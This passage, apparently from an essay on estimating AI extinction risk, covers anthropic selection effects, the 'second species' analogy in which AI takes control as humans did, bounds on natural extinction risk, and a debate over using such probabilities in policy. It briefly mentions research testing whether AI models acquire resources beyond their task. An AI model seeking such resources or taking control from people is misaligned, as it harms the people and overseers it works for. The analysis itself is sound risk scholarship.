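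Crisford finds that the shadow can return only if we assume that there are a very large number of inhabited planets and that people compare themselves only with observers at the same stage of their planet's history. It is hard to say what "the same stage" would mean for aliens.

The writer Scott Alexander raised another objection in the comments on *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post by Rose (2024) that links to Thomas's paper. Most planets probably cannot support life, he argued, and our living on one that can is no evidence against that. He asked why selection should matter there but not for disasters. A commenter called Trammell replied that our survival is evidence that the Earth is safe for life, but not that other planets are.

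Trammell's distinction matters for rules A and B, which are about how often capable agents take control. If the Earth is the only planet where a capable species ever appeared, under rule B there was a 90% chance that no dominant species would exist to ask the question. Since one does exist, the evidence favours rule A by the full 10 to 1. If there are billions of such planets, some species would take control and ask under either rule, so the ratio could be close to 1 to 1. Philosophers disagree about this second case, and some think the ratio is still 10 to 1 because rule A would produce ten times as many species that ask.

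Thomas's argument is convincing for eruptions on Earth, but the selection problem is harder to remove from the second species argument, whose proponents chose humans as their example because humans took control. Thomas imagines a man who looks for ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has died of a heart attack, but he learns hardly anything about the diet from this, because he went looking for survivors. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, he would have learned a great deal. Someone who uses humans to show what intelligence leads to is more like the man who looked for survivors.

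### What 200,000 years of survival show

Although humans have never gone extinct, how long they have survived limits how high the natural risk of extinction can be. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant yearly risk *μ*, so the chance of surviving *t* years is *e* to the power of −*μt*. They then ask how high *μ* could be before humanity's long survival became very unlikely.

| Length of the record | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of lasting this long | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in a million chance |
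|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, cautious date) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, older fossils) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (all human species) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The true natural risk is therefore almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, and probably far lower.

They also tested whether a selection effect could have distorted the result. Humans may have needed a long time to develop science, in which case anyone able to study the record of human survival would find a long one, even if the risk of extinction were high. They modelled this in four ways. In the simplest, a single chance event turns early humans into a species that can study its own past. Even if that event were extremely unlikely, accounting for the selection effect would less than double the highest plausible risk. This is because if humans usually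 died out within 1,000 years, the few who developed science in time would have done so quickly and would find only a short history behind them.

The bound fails if developing science always takes nearly 200,000 years, because every species that studied its past would then find that it had survived at least that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible, since chance affects almost every biological and cultural change. They point out that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such things became widespread in Europe. The survival of other mammals also fits the bound, and most of those species could have died out without affecting our ability to study them.

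Thomas thinks the test was unnecessary because humans had time to develop science, which is itself evidence that the risk was low. The original bound holds either way.

The bound does not apply to AI, however, because it covers only dangers that have stayed constant or become smaller over human history, and people did not live alongside advanced AI for any of those 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use nuclear war to show how quickly a new danger could exceed the bound. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their highest bound.

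### What a single case can do

One case can show that something is possible. In December 1967, the surgeon Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant, and the patient lived for 18 days. The operation proved that a transplanted heart could work, but the next patient couldn't learn from it how likely they were to survive. Similarly, the rise of humans shows that a physically weak newcomer can take control from stronger animals, but it gives very little idea of how often that would happen. Statisticians can use a Jeffreys prior to turn one success in one trial into an estimated 75% chance of success, but that number depends heavily on the prior.

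A single case can also support a *mechanism*, an explanation of how one thing leads to another. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. Engineers could test the rubber separately, so they didn't need a second disaster to learn that cold launches were dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman showed on television that a piece of the rubber lost its springiness in iced water.

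Researchers can test parts of the explanation for human power in the same way. They have compared how well children and chimpanzees copy solutions, and studied what happened when the Polar Inuit lost the people who knew how to make kayaks. They can also test whether AI models pass on what they learn to other copies of themselves, and whether the models try to acquire resources their task doesn't require. Each result can strengthen or weaken the comparison between humans and AI, even though researchers can't observe a second planet to compare with ours.

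This is a good reply to critics who dismiss the human precedent because it is only one case. But a prediction based on a mechanism is only as reliable as the mechanism's least certain step. Engineers knew that the next shuttle would use the same kind of seal unless they replaced it, while nobody knows whether an AI would take land and food from other species as humans do.

### Should governments use these probabilities?

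In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways: with similar past cases, with a reliable theory, or with a record of good forecasts. They think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as precedents for AI risk, because neither shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They contrast AI with asteroids, for which scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones happen. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

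That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and forecasters disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the experienced forecasters gave 1% or less.

Past forecasts can't show who is right, because ordinary scoring methods barely detect people who exaggerate tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who always gives the correct probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. The same method gives an infinite penalty to someone who says 0% about an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore suspect that forecasters give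 high numbers to be safe.

Their conclusion is about using these numbers in policy, not about forecasting in general. A government that limits what people may do should be able to explain why, and they don't think a guess is enough. They support forecasts of things such as AI's effect on jobs, which people can check within a few years.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people make forecasts whether or not they use numbers. Calling a risk "negligible" is a vague forecast. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what expressions of likelihood meant, they gave very different numbers for the same phrase. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that forecasts can help policymakers identify the warning signs of a catastrophe, even if nobody trusts the exact probability.

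In one of Hickman's examples, two people disagree about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. One puts it at one in a million and the other at 10%. Both would become more worried if a cyberattack that used AI shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1% chance and says it would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. Hickman doesn't mention this, but it supports the case for using numbers, since nobody could have spotted the contradiction if the person had only said "very unlikely".

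Hickman also describes Metaculus users' forecasts of whether Russia would invade Ukraine. They gave a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, while published articles were still contradicting one another. Russia invaded on 24 February. This suggests that forecasting can work for wars, but it is weak evidence that it works for AI, because forecasters had many past invasions to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say they would not believe an excellent election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens were about to land.

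Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these numbers cannot justify a law by themselves, and Hickman is right that they can still help people reason and notice what would change their minds. But a lack of evidence does not justify a low estimate either, because nobody can show that a risk is small if they cannot calculate it. A reader made a similar point in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, which is also a confident claim about something unprecedented.

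Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this in a footnote, where they say that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates, so high estimates need more scrutiny than low ones. This is a reasonable rule for deciding when a government may act, but it is not evidence about the size of the risk, just as acquitting a defendant for lack of evidence doesn't show that he is innocent. Governments also don't always put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Drug companies, for example, have to show that a medicine is safe before they can sell it.

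Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader agrees, but asks that they also do so if the risk is high. Requiring AI companies to report serious incidents would probably pass both tests, since it costs fairly little and could reveal a growing danger early. A ban on developing more capable AI is much harder to judge this way, because it would be very costly if the risk were negligible but could be justified if the risk were high.
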